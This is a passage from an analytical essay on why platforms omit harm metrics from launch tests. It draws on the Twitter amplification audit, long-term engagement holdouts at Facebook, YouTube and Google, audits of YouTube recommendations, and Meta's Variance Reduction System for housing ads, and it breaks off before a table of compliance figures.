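Companies may find it easier to include harm in a launch test if the test looks familiar to engineers. A practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that his or her organisation wanted a short list of checks like those for ordinary software, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Researchers tend to publish large benchmarks instead, and it is often unclear which items belong on such a list. Thirty cases could miss a lot of harm, but a team that already runs software checks before each release could add them to its list.

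### Who takes the risk of objecting

When no rule stops a harmful launch, somebody has to object. Dave left one employer because he expected to have to tell teams to "pull the plug" on a product just before its release. He would have had no protection if he did so, and he thought people in his position were often too junior to make such decisions. A colleague who shipped the same product on time would have improved the metrics that decide promotions.

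Junior staff have more reason to keep quiet. Deng and colleagues report that one researcher worried about people under 18 misusing a face-swapping algorithm but said nothing because the manager was excited about the work. Another researcher told them that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms.

Several people told Ali and colleagues that the burden falls most heavily on staff from marginalised groups, who often care most about the work because they have faced discrimination. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

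People with bad experiences may be more willing to give such interviews. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to recruit 25, and Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 potential participants they didn't know and interviewed one. Many others declined because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews therefore can't show how often companies ignore a warning. But the four studies, with 88 participants in total, describe much the same obstacles in different kinds of company and over several years.

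### Twitter's audit of political amplification

Twitter had an unusually strong team for this work. In 2021 it hired Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, to lead its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group. That October, Twitter published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), an audit in which its staff and outside academics tested whether its ranking favoured some political parties over others.

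When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users, nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a feed that showed the newest posts first. For their audit, Huszár and colleagues compared this holdout group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. They calculated how much further posts from each party's elected politicians in seven countries reached in the ranked group, after adjusting for the groups' different sizes. An amplification of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means twice the reach.

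| Country | Main party of the left or centre-left | Main party of the right |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals: 43% | Conservatives: 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour: 112% | Conservatives: 176% |

Ranking multiplied the reach of Canada's Conservatives by 2.67 and that of the Liberals by 1.43. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, with Germany the exception. The audit didn't find that ranking favoured extreme parties over moderate ones, or that an individual politician's party was significantly linked to how much the algorithm amplified that person.

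Twitter's staff learned this by using an existing holdout to answer a new question, so the lack of a suitable tool can't explain why the company published no such result in the five years before. Deciding how to respond was harder, because the audit could not explain the difference. Right-wing posts may simply have drawn more engagement. Twitter said it needed further analysis before deciding whether to change anything. It had announced no guardrail limiting how far one party's amplification could exceed another's.

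Another of the team's audits had a clearer effect. In May 2021 the team reported that the software that cropped photos for previews slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter largely stopped using the software and let users see how their photos would appear before posting. Showing more of a photo probably had little effect on Twitter's business, whereas changing how political posts were ranked could have affected engagement across the whole feed.

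About a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, the company laid off around half its staff and dissolved the ethics team. When Gauthier and colleagues later tested the political effects of X's feed, they had to recruit their own participants, about one for every 400 accounts in Twitter's holdout.

Twitter seems to have kept some measurement by party for a while. The ranking code it published in March 2023 included labels for posts by Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only for statistics, to check that changes did not favour one group. After a public outcry, the company removed them from the published code. If the engineers were right, Twitter's routine tests had tracked something close to what the audit had measured, but it is unknown whether a bad result ever stopped a change.

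### Who benefits from the defaults

The main objection to blaming tools and teams is that people with the power to change a default keep it only while it suits them. Netflix gave up RMSE once it had better information about what kept customers subscribed. Facebook created its score for "meaningful social interactions" when it changed the goal of its feed. Companies that can replace their main metrics can also add a harm metric to a launch report.

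Companies can also change the boundaries between teams. Most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their companies had no formal ethics process, and some contrasted this with the established checks for privacy and security. Someone at those companies had decided that a privacy or security problem was reason enough to delay a launch. Twitter also chose to dissolve its ethics team.

Habit still explains some of why evaluations leave out harm. Dave often met teams who feared that ethics recommendations would make their models less accurate, but he found that the recommendations didn't do so in practice. Those teams apparently resisted the changes because they had never tried them. An engineer who sees only clicks will also favour clicks, even without the growth bonus in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

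Habit is a weaker explanation once someone has pointed out the missing metric, because managers should be willing to correct an oversight when staff show them how. Some companies in these studies instead asked for proof that reducing harm would pay, or left the work to volunteers. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations acted most often in response to disastrous media coverage. Some of their interviewees had learned to use this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

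## Whether reducing harm costs engagement in the long run

Some companies demanded proof that reducing harm would be profitable, and that proof exists for some kinds of harm. Facebook and YouTube both ran experiments in which people who saw less junk used the product more after months or years. If the same were true of harm in general, a company that cared only about profit would add harm metrics to its launch tests without prompting, so the profit motive could not explain why they are missing.

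### Clickbait and tabloid-style videos

Facebook ran an experiment that its staff called the minimal integrity holdout. A random group of users got a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait, spam and other poor posts. Cunningham and colleagues report the results, citing a leaked 2019 document and a later book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising, made the most difference.

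The summary gives no figure for the loss after two years. Facebook may also have kept adding quality terms to everyone else's feed during that time, which would have widened the gap between the two groups. Even so, the one-month result was misleading about the direction of the long-term effect.

YouTube found the same pattern when it lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. YouTube had accepted a similar loss in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

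### What a two-week test would have shown

Suppose a change like YouTube's cuts watch time by 0.8% on the first day, because people see fewer videos they can't resist. It also makes them slowly more inclined to come back, which eventually adds 1.2%. Half of that gain arrives in the first 50 days, half of the rest in the next 50, and so on. After t days the net effect, in per cent, is:

−0.8 + 1.2 × (1 − 2^(−t/50))

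These numbers are invented, but they fit YouTube's two published results:

| Time since the change | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| First day | −0.80% |
| 2 weeks | −0.59% |
| 3 weeks | −0.50% |
| 3 months | +0.06% |
| 1 year | +0.39% |

The change breaks even after about 79 days, so a two-week test would show a clear loss. A rule like Spotify's, which fails any change that worsens a watched metric, would reject it. Running the two-week test on more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

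Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that it is hard to convince anyone that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years, when nobody really knows what will be. Jonathan Stray added that smaller platforms can't run long-term experiments and that the large ones keep their results secret. A smaller company may therefore drop its clickbait filter after a short test and never learn how the filter would have affected engagement in the long run.

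Long holdouts can also harm the people in them. Facebook's experiment with its safety measures turned off, apparently the same one, exposed users to more misinformation and "sexual/shocking" content, according to a *Washington Post* report on Haugen's documents. The holdouts Meta now publicly describes are much milder. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company delays enforcement on a small sample of rule-breaking content for up to seven days, and never on the most severe kinds. These holdouts can show how much enforcement reduces the spread of bad posts, but not whether people who see more of them for two years stop coming back.

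### How Google put a slow effect into its launch formula

Google's researchers studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads on the search page learn to ignore ads in general. An extra ad can bring in money today but make users less willing to click for months afterwards. Google found a way to account for this slow effect without waiting for it each time.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running a long A/B test and tracking the gap between the groups failed to measure the slow effect of showing extra ads. Seasonal changes and updates to the search engine altered the ads' immediate effect, and even small changes of this kind hid the slow effect.

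They solved this by showing both groups the same ads for a period after the test. Suppose one group has had extra ads for three months and the other has not. Once Google removes the extra ads, the two groups see identical pages, so if the first group still clicks less often, it must have learned to do so during the test.

This method gives an answer only at the end, so the researchers also drew a new random set of users each day from people who normally saw ordinary ads, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. Comparing them with the long-term group on the same day showed how much the long-term group had learned so far. Google assigned cookies, which identify browsers, rather than people to the groups, so someone who cleared their cookies would have counted as a new user.

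In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly this curve:

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the final change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten. If a new layout immediately raises ad clicks by 5% but users end up 8% less willing to click, a short test would show only the gain, while the long-run result would be 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966, a loss of 3.4%.

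Google then built a model to predict L from things it could measure immediately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that L depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. Google added the predicted long-run effect to the criterion it used to judge experiments. Each study behind the model took about three months, so there were very few data points to fit, but Google trusted the results enough to change its ad auction in 2011. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years. Hohnhold and his co-authors say this was good for both users and the business.

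Much of this method could be used outside advertising. A platform could use it to find out whether people who see more bullying later visit less often, and then include a predicted loss of visits in every launch test. The platform would first have to approve and run enough long experiments on bullying to fit the model.

Evidence from other companies on ads is mixed. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which the group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listeners reacted three times as strongly as a one-month test would have suggested. But the extra ads also persuaded more of them to pay for the ad-free version, so Pandora recovered some of its loss.

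Facebook's users seem much less sensitive to ads than Pandora's listeners. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users and hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the platform. With 18% of the ads per hour and 106% of the hours, Facebook would show about 19% as many ads as before. If the long-run response were three times as large as this, as it was at Pandora, Facebook would still show only about 21% as many. A cut that large would not plausibly be profitable, even in the long run.

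### Three years of extra points for anger

Some harm reductions have caused the company no measurable loss. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, based on Haugen's documents, that Facebook then lowered the weight on anger to four likes in 2018, one and a half in 2020, and zero in September 2020.

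After the last step, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and according to one document, their overall activity was unaffected. The published account doesn't say how long Facebook measured this or how small a loss it could have detected. At the same time, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes and stopped counting one-character comments, so the result may reflect the combined changes.

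One would still expect the effect on activity to be small, because the angry reaction was rare. A 2020 document listed 429 million a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from those three. But they were concentrated on the posts that caused trouble, so removing the points for angry reactions affected those posts a lot and the rest very little.

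Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Starting that July, staff circulated proposals to give angry reactions less weight. The company dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because Facebook preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another.

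Lost engagement is a poor explanation for that delay. Cunningham offers a better one in *Ranking by Engagement*: platforms dislike hosting sensitive content, but they also dislike being caught making judgments about it, particularly when politics is involved. A lower weight on anger would have looked like a judgment about which feelings deserve attention. (Facebook may of course have expected a cost that never came.)

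A 15-day Facebook test is harder to classify. It ranked political posts by predicted "worth your time" survey answers and cut views of misinformation by 12%. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists an internal launch announcement for political ranking with "Worth Your Time" in its title, so the company apparently shipped some version. Several platforms told Cunningham's workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with long-term retention. But according to the workshop summary, there is no clear public evidence that ranking by such predictions keeps users, and Facebook's test was too short to show whether it does.

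### LinkedIn's lists of job candidates

LinkedIn tested a harm metric alongside its business metrics. Recruiters pay to search its members, and a ranking can put men above equally suitable women. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a remedy. For each search, LinkedIn calculated the share of women among the qualified candidates and reordered the results so that the top of the list roughly matched it. If 40% of the qualified candidates were women, the first ten results would include at least four women. Subject to such limits, LinkedIn still ranked the candidates with the highest scores first.

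LinkedIn ran an A/B test of a new ranking for searches in its recruiting product. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and LinkedIn found no effect on its business metrics. It then gave the new ranking to every user of the product. It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses it.

This harm falls on the candidates, who aren't the paying customers, so recruiters had no reason to complain about the old lists. Recruiters also lost little from the new ones, presumably because candidates with nearly equal scores are nearly interchangeable. LinkedIn measured the harm and launched the new lists, but it might have decided differently if recruiters had sent fewer messages during the test. Its engineers knew of such conflicts elsewhere on the site. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, call engagement and revenue "two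 critical, yet often conflicting objectives".

### Chronological feeds and limits on use

Critics of engagement ranking often propose showing the newest posts first. Every platform that has reported on this found that people then use it less, and that the loss persists. In a 2018 Facebook experiment with a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed as a holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

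Here a short test shows the right direction of the effect but underestimates its size. A company that looked only at the first ten days might have thought a chronological feed would reduce engagement fairly little.

These experiments are weaker evidence about whether reducing harm lowers engagement, because a chronological feed removes useful personalisation and some quality filters along with the engagement predictions. On Twitter, the share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological group, and Facebook's chronological users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feeds therefore lowered engagement without reducing either harm.

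Limits on heavy use more clearly reduce engagement. A teenager who closes TikTok at midnight instead of two in the morning watches two hours less, so TikTok can show fewer ads. The company could make up the lost revenue only if such teenagers stayed with the app for years longer than they otherwise would. TikTok's staff evidently didn't count on that, since they treated a 5% fall in time spent as an acceptable loss.

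Companies can limit how much engagement they lose to a protection by making it a setting that users have to find and turn on. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit and by Cunningham and colleagues, compared two ways of offering hidden like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% kept it on when it was the default. A launch test of the opt-in version would have found almost no loss of engagement, mostly because almost nobody was using it.

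### Toxic posts that people want to see

Cunningham argues that the long-run effect depends on the type of content. Clickbait and scams attract clicks but give people a bad experience, so they eventually drive users away. Nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan attacks attract clicks and also bring people back. If he is right, demoting this second group permanently reduces engagement, and running a test for longer would only confirm the loss. In Facebook's "bad for the world" trial, a strong demotion reduced visits. That loss may have been permanent for this reason, or visits may have needed longer to recover.

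Cunningham worked in the industry, but his essay states this as a general observation and gives no numbers. He also writes that users often express fairly positive attitudes to content that platforms consider sensitive. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by contrast, reports an experiment in which Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile posts about the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. People can still return every day to content they say they don't want. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger but may have reinforced echo chambers.

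Removing toxic posts may not even help the people who would have seen them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave 664 people a browser extension that, for some of them, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, that group's symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others (range roughly 0.05 to 0.25). Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect. The people shown fewer toxic posts also felt lonelier, and the effect was larger for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

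The extension hid anything that its classifier predicted a third of human raters would call toxic, which probably included many ordinary quarrels among people the user knew. A platform that demoted only the worst abuse might get a different result. The experiment also studied the readers of toxic posts, not the people those posts attacked. Still, it is a reason not to assume that less toxicity will make users happier and that happier users will stay.

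### How small a loss the 2026 experiments could detect

Stray and colleagues state the most hopeful recent result in their paper's title, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*. They tested their five rankings with unusual care. For instance, the browser extension they used delivered every feed after the same half-second delay, so that no feed would put people off by loading more slowly than the others.

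"Without sacrificing engagement" can only mean without a large loss, because the experiment was too small to reliably detect a small one. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Each of the five new rankings went to a seventh of the users, or about 1,340 people, and the ordinary feed went to two sevenths, or about 2,680. If the standard deviation of people's time on a platform equals the average, comparing one ranking with the ordinary feed can reliably detect a change of about 9%, and pooling all five rankings lowers this to about 6%. Using records of each person's earlier activity would make smaller changes detectable, but a 0.5% loss, like YouTube's at three weeks, would still be very hard to detect. A large company would certainly care about a loss of that size.

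The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still use the ordinary feed on their phones. Engagement may therefore have held up better than it would in a full launch. But the experiment lasted six months, long enough for some delayed benefits to appear.

### Which harms a profit-seeking company would measure

Whether reducing a harm pays seems to depend mostly on who suffers it and whether they respond by leaving:

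| Long-run effect on the company | Who bears the harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing it pays, after a delay | Users, who notice and come back less | Clickbait, tabloid-style videos, poor search ads |
| Reducing it costs nothing measurable | People whose losses barely affect use | Points for angry reactions, unrepresentative lists of candidates |
| Reducing it costs money for good | Users who keep coming back anyway, or people outside the audience | Late-night use by teenagers, hate speech that its audience enjoys |

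Short-run targets for individual teams, rather than profit, can explain why a company would fail to measure the first kind of harm. An engineer who demotes clickbait has to report a loss this quarter, while the gain shows up two years later in someone else's results. Profit can't explain the second kind either, so it needs another explanation, such as Facebook's reluctance to rank emotions. Profit can still explain the third kind. A company that accepted only those harm metrics that improve retention would therefore protect its users well against clickbait but do little about hate speech.

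The placement of hate speech and harassment is the least certain, partly because ordinary A/B tests exaggerate how much engagement a company loses by reducing them. Suppose a change makes each harasser spend 10 minutes less on the app a day, while their ten victims each spend 2 minutes more. If the company launched it to everyone, daily use would rise by a net 10 minutes per harasser. A test on 5% of users would show only the harassers' 10-minute drop and miss the victims' gain, because the victims are spread across both the test and control groups.

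## Two outside audits that led to new metrics

YouTube and Meta each adopted new harm metrics after outsiders showed what their algorithms were doing. YouTube responded to criticism of extreme and misleading videos with metrics that it chose itself and can change when it likes. After critics objected that housing advertisements reached some racial groups more than others, Meta agreed on a metric with the US Justice Department, along with targets that a court could enforce.

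### Advertisements on extremist videos

In February 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were running on extremist videos and helping to fund the people who posted them. The British government suspended its YouTube advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon did the same. Mars, Adidas and others followed in November, after reports that their advertisements appeared with videos of children on which adults had left sexual comments.

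Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, wrote a program that followed them from one video to the next. In 2018 *The Guardian* used his results to argue that the algorithm favoured divisive and false videos. That year in the *New York Times*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies and then getting recommendations for white supremacist videos. These accounts showed that YouTube made such recommendations, but not how many ordinary viewers got them.

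Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg in April 2019 that Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who left Google in 2016, had already proposed a middle category for videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules. Under his proposal, which the company rejected, YouTube would keep these videos on the site but stop recommending them.

### YouTube's borderline-content system

In January 2019 YouTube announced a very similar change. It would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses or claiming the Earth is flat. It expected this to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site.

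Human raters use published guidelines to judge whether a sample of videos is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube says it may collect up to nine opinions on one video and ask doctors about medical claims. A classifier trained on these judgments then scores the rest of the site. YouTube ranks a video lower if the classifier scores it as borderline, but people can still reach it through a search, a link or a subscription.

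In December 2019 YouTube reported that more than 30 such changes had led Americans to spend 70% less time on borderline videos reached through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure covers only that part of borderline viewing. If people watch 100 hours of flat-Earth videos, and 30 of those hours come from such recommendations, a 70% cut removes 21 hours and leaves 79. YouTube did not publish the starting amount, so outsiders can't tell how much borderline viewing was left.

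Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid independently checked YouTube's figure in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). Starting in October 2018, they collected about 8 million recommendations that YouTube attached to videos from more than 1,000 popular channels, and they trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy theories. By May 2019, conspiracy videos were about 70% less common among the recommendations than when YouTube announced the change, but by early 2020 the reduction had shrunk to about 40%. The check used no personal viewing history and counted recommendations, not watch time, so it can't confirm YouTube's exact figure, but the results show that YouTube had changed its recommendations and that part of the improvement didn't last.

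It is unclear whether the change reduced engagement. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendations, wrote in 2021 that the company had no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and he said a typical flat-Earth video got few views. Bergen reported that a YouTube employee had once grouped "alt-right" videos as if they were a genre and found that they rivalled music, sport and video games for engagement. Both could be right, since a category with many videos can attract a large audience even if a typical video in it does not.

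### The violative view rate

In April 2021 YouTube began publishing its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of views, much as Meta does for prevalence, and the rate excludes spam.

The first published rate was 0.16 to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. YouTube (2021) said this was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017, so the earlier rate must have been nearly 0.6% or higher. YouTube had tracked the rate internally since 2017, the year advertisers started to leave. It credited much of the fall to its investment in machine learning and said its automated systems now detected 94% of rule-breaking videos.

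YouTube has therefore reported two falls of about 70%, first in watch time for borderline videos and later in views of videos that break the rules. Borderline videos by definition don't break the rules, so watching them doesn't raise the violative view rate. That rate, which YouTube publishes every quarter, leaves out most of what the press had complained about in 2018.

Like prevalence, the rate depends on which videos the company judges to break its rules. The NZ Herald pointed out in 2021 that the rate may fall if YouTube judges fewer videos to break the rules, and that nobody independent audited the data. A YouTube manager did not rule out a future audit. Stricter rules can also raise the rate even if viewers watch the same videos as before. In early 2025 the company adopted stricter rules on online gambling, which slightly raised the rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines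 enforcement visible changes*.

### Why audits of YouTube disagree

Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published the best-known academic study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, in 2020. According to *AutoLike* (2025), they started from a few known channels and found related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. They sorted the resulting 349 channels into mainstream media and three political groups: the "alt-right", which included white nationalists, and the milder "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web".

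Outsiders can't see who watches what on YouTube, so Ribeiro and colleagues used more than 72 million comments to follow people over time. Many of those who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder channels. The researchers also collected more than 2 million video and channel recommendations, made without any viewing history. The alt-lite was easy to reach from the intellectual dark web through these recommendations, but the alt-right could be reached only through recommended channels.

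The comments show that some people moved towards more extreme channels, but not why. They might have followed a recommendation or a friend's link, or their own politics might have been changing. People who comment are also a small and unusually keen part of the audience.

In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied viewers directly, using the web browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to such videos. What people watched on YouTube mostly matched what they read elsewhere on the web.

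Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2023, using records collected from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most people who watched extremist channels already held hostile views about women or racial minorities, and viewers often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who didn't subscribe.

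Results from simulated accounts look more worrying. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts on political videos and recorded what YouTube recommended next. The share of recommendations from channels the researchers considered problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, grew as the accounts followed one recommendation after another, but it never exceeded 2.5%. Still, more than 36% of the accounts got at least one such recommendation, so this is another case in which a small share of items reaches a large share of users.

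Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose YouTube shows 100 recommendations to each of 1,000 viewers, and one in each viewer's list is for an extremist video. A study of recommendations would correctly find an extremist video in every list. If 20 viewers click, and 15 of them already subscribe to extremist channels, a study of viewing would also be correct to report that 98% of people watched nothing extremist and that recommendations brought in only five newcomers. At that rate, recommendations would bring in 10 million newcomers among 2 billion users.

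A simulated account also chooses videos by a fixed rule, whereas people often ignore what YouTube suggests. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs replay real people's viewing histories and then follow the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan content than the people watched themselves, especially for people who had watched a lot of it. The recommendations may still have been less moderate than a feed designed to avoid extreme content.

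The studies also didn't test the same algorithm. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limited their 2024 conclusion to the period since YouTube's 2019 changes. No one outside the company can now test the recommendations of 2017, so a reassuring result today doesn't show that the earlier complaints were wrong. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that many audits of that platform were hard to reproduce and that their results soon went out of date. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) examines a possible influence that most audits ignore, the data that Google collects about people on other websites.

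### From excluded groups to skewed delivery

Facebook's advertising system first came under scrutiny for the choices it gave advertisers. In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing-related advertisement that excluded people with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity", and Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. According to a 2022 ProPublica account, the company then promised a system to catch and review discriminatory advertisements. When ProPublica tried again in November 2017, Facebook approved dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

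In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to limit how advertisers could target housing ads. But targeting only determines who may see an ad, and Facebook's algorithm then selects which of those people do. *Discrimination through Optimization*, by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, tested the algorithm's selection that same year.

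The researchers ran sets of advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and targeting, and changed only the content. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so they used North Carolina's public voter records to build audiences with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, then inferred race from where the advertisements appeared. Advertisements for lumberjack jobs reached an audience about 90% male and 72% white. Advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience about 75% Black. The audiences for housing advertisements were also skewed by race.

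In another test, they made the pictures almost transparent, so the images looked blank to people but software could still read them. The skew remained, which was good evidence that Facebook's system was using the picture to predict who would be interested, before anyone reacted to it.

The skew can come from the way Facebook auctions each advertising slot. The advertisement with the highest total value wins, where:

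total value = bid × estimated chance of a click + quality score

Suppose a landlord bids $1 a click to advertise a flat, and Facebook predicts that 2% of white users and 1% of Black users will click. Showing the advertisement once is then worth 2 cents for a white user and 1 cent for a Black user. If a shoe advertisement with the same quality score is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the flat wins every slot with white users and none with Black users. Black users never see the flat, even though they were predicted to click half as often as white users. Real auctions have many competitors, so the result would be less extreme, but it could still be skewed without anyone at the landlord's office or Facebook intending to discriminate.

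### The housing case and the 2022 settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 over both ad targeting and ad delivery, and charged the company with discrimination on 28 March 2019. The Justice Department sued and settled at the same time in June 2022, in what it called its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). By comparison, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with the states over teenagers, according to Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*.

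Meta also had to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads. The tool found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Facebook had introduced it as a fairer replacement for an older one. Sapiezynski and others had found in tests that it still produced biased audiences.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) most importantly required Meta to build a new system and agree with the department on numerical targets for it by the end of that year. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. They did agree, and in January 2023 the department announced the targets and said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

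### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta applies its Variance Reduction System (VRS) when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. Meta also checks for advertisers who fail to declare this.

Meta then works out who could have seen the advertisement. This eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to how many advertisements they saw. For example, if 100 women saw 60 each and 100 men saw 40 each, the eligible audience counts as 60% female. The weighting therefore builds differences in how much each group uses Meta's apps into the comparison. Meta measures the audience from a sample of about 6,000 people.

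Meta takes people's sex from what they have put in their profiles. It doesn't keep a record of their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of a group from surnames and postcodes, using American census statistics. It also adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to work out anyone's race from them.

Next, Meta compares the eligible audience with the people who have actually seen the advertisement. It adds up the differences between the shares of each group and halves the total:

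gap = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of views|

This is the smallest share of views that would have to go to someone from a different group to make the two audiences match. Meta calls it the variance, although statisticians use that word differently.

The advertisement for the flat might look like this:

| Group | Eligible audience | First 1,000 views | First 2,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
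| Black | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 14.5% |
| White | 55% | 68% | 58.5% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gap | | 13% | 3.5% |

After 1,000 views, the differences are 10, 3, 13 and 0 points. The gap is half their total of 26, or 13%. To close it, Meta would have had to show the flat 100 more times to Black users, 30 more times to Hispanic users and 130 fewer times to white users.

VRS can't change those views, but it can influence later ones by changing the bid. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers did this. Whenever a housing advertisement is up for auction, a model uses the latest gap and a summary of the user's activity, but not the user's race or sex, to predict whether showing the advertisement to this person would narrow the gap. If so, VRS multiplies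 the bid by a fixed number, large enough to put a housing advertisement first in about 40% of auctions. Otherwise it can lower the bid. There are separate models for race and sex, and if their outputs differ, VRS uses the more cautious one.

In the example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 would raise the value of showing the flat ad to a Black user from 1 cent to 1.6 cents, just enough to beat the shoe ad. If this happens often enough during the second 1,000 views, the gap over all 2,000 falls to 3.5%.

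Meta's engineers tested VRS in an ordinary A/B test. The version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the number of housing advertisements with a gap above 10% by about 76% for sex and 54% for race. The test ran for two weeks, a normal length for a launch test, and that was long enough for a harm metric to show a clear result. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the 2019 study that exposed the problem, was by then at Meta and co-wrote the paper.

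### Targets and results

The settlement sets targets for the share of advertisements whose gap stays within 10%, and within 5%, so not every advertisement has to reach a balanced audience. Every four months, Meta has to report its results to a reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), from October of that year, reports that Meta met all the targets. So does Guidehouse's report from March. For advertisements with at least 300 views, the figures were:

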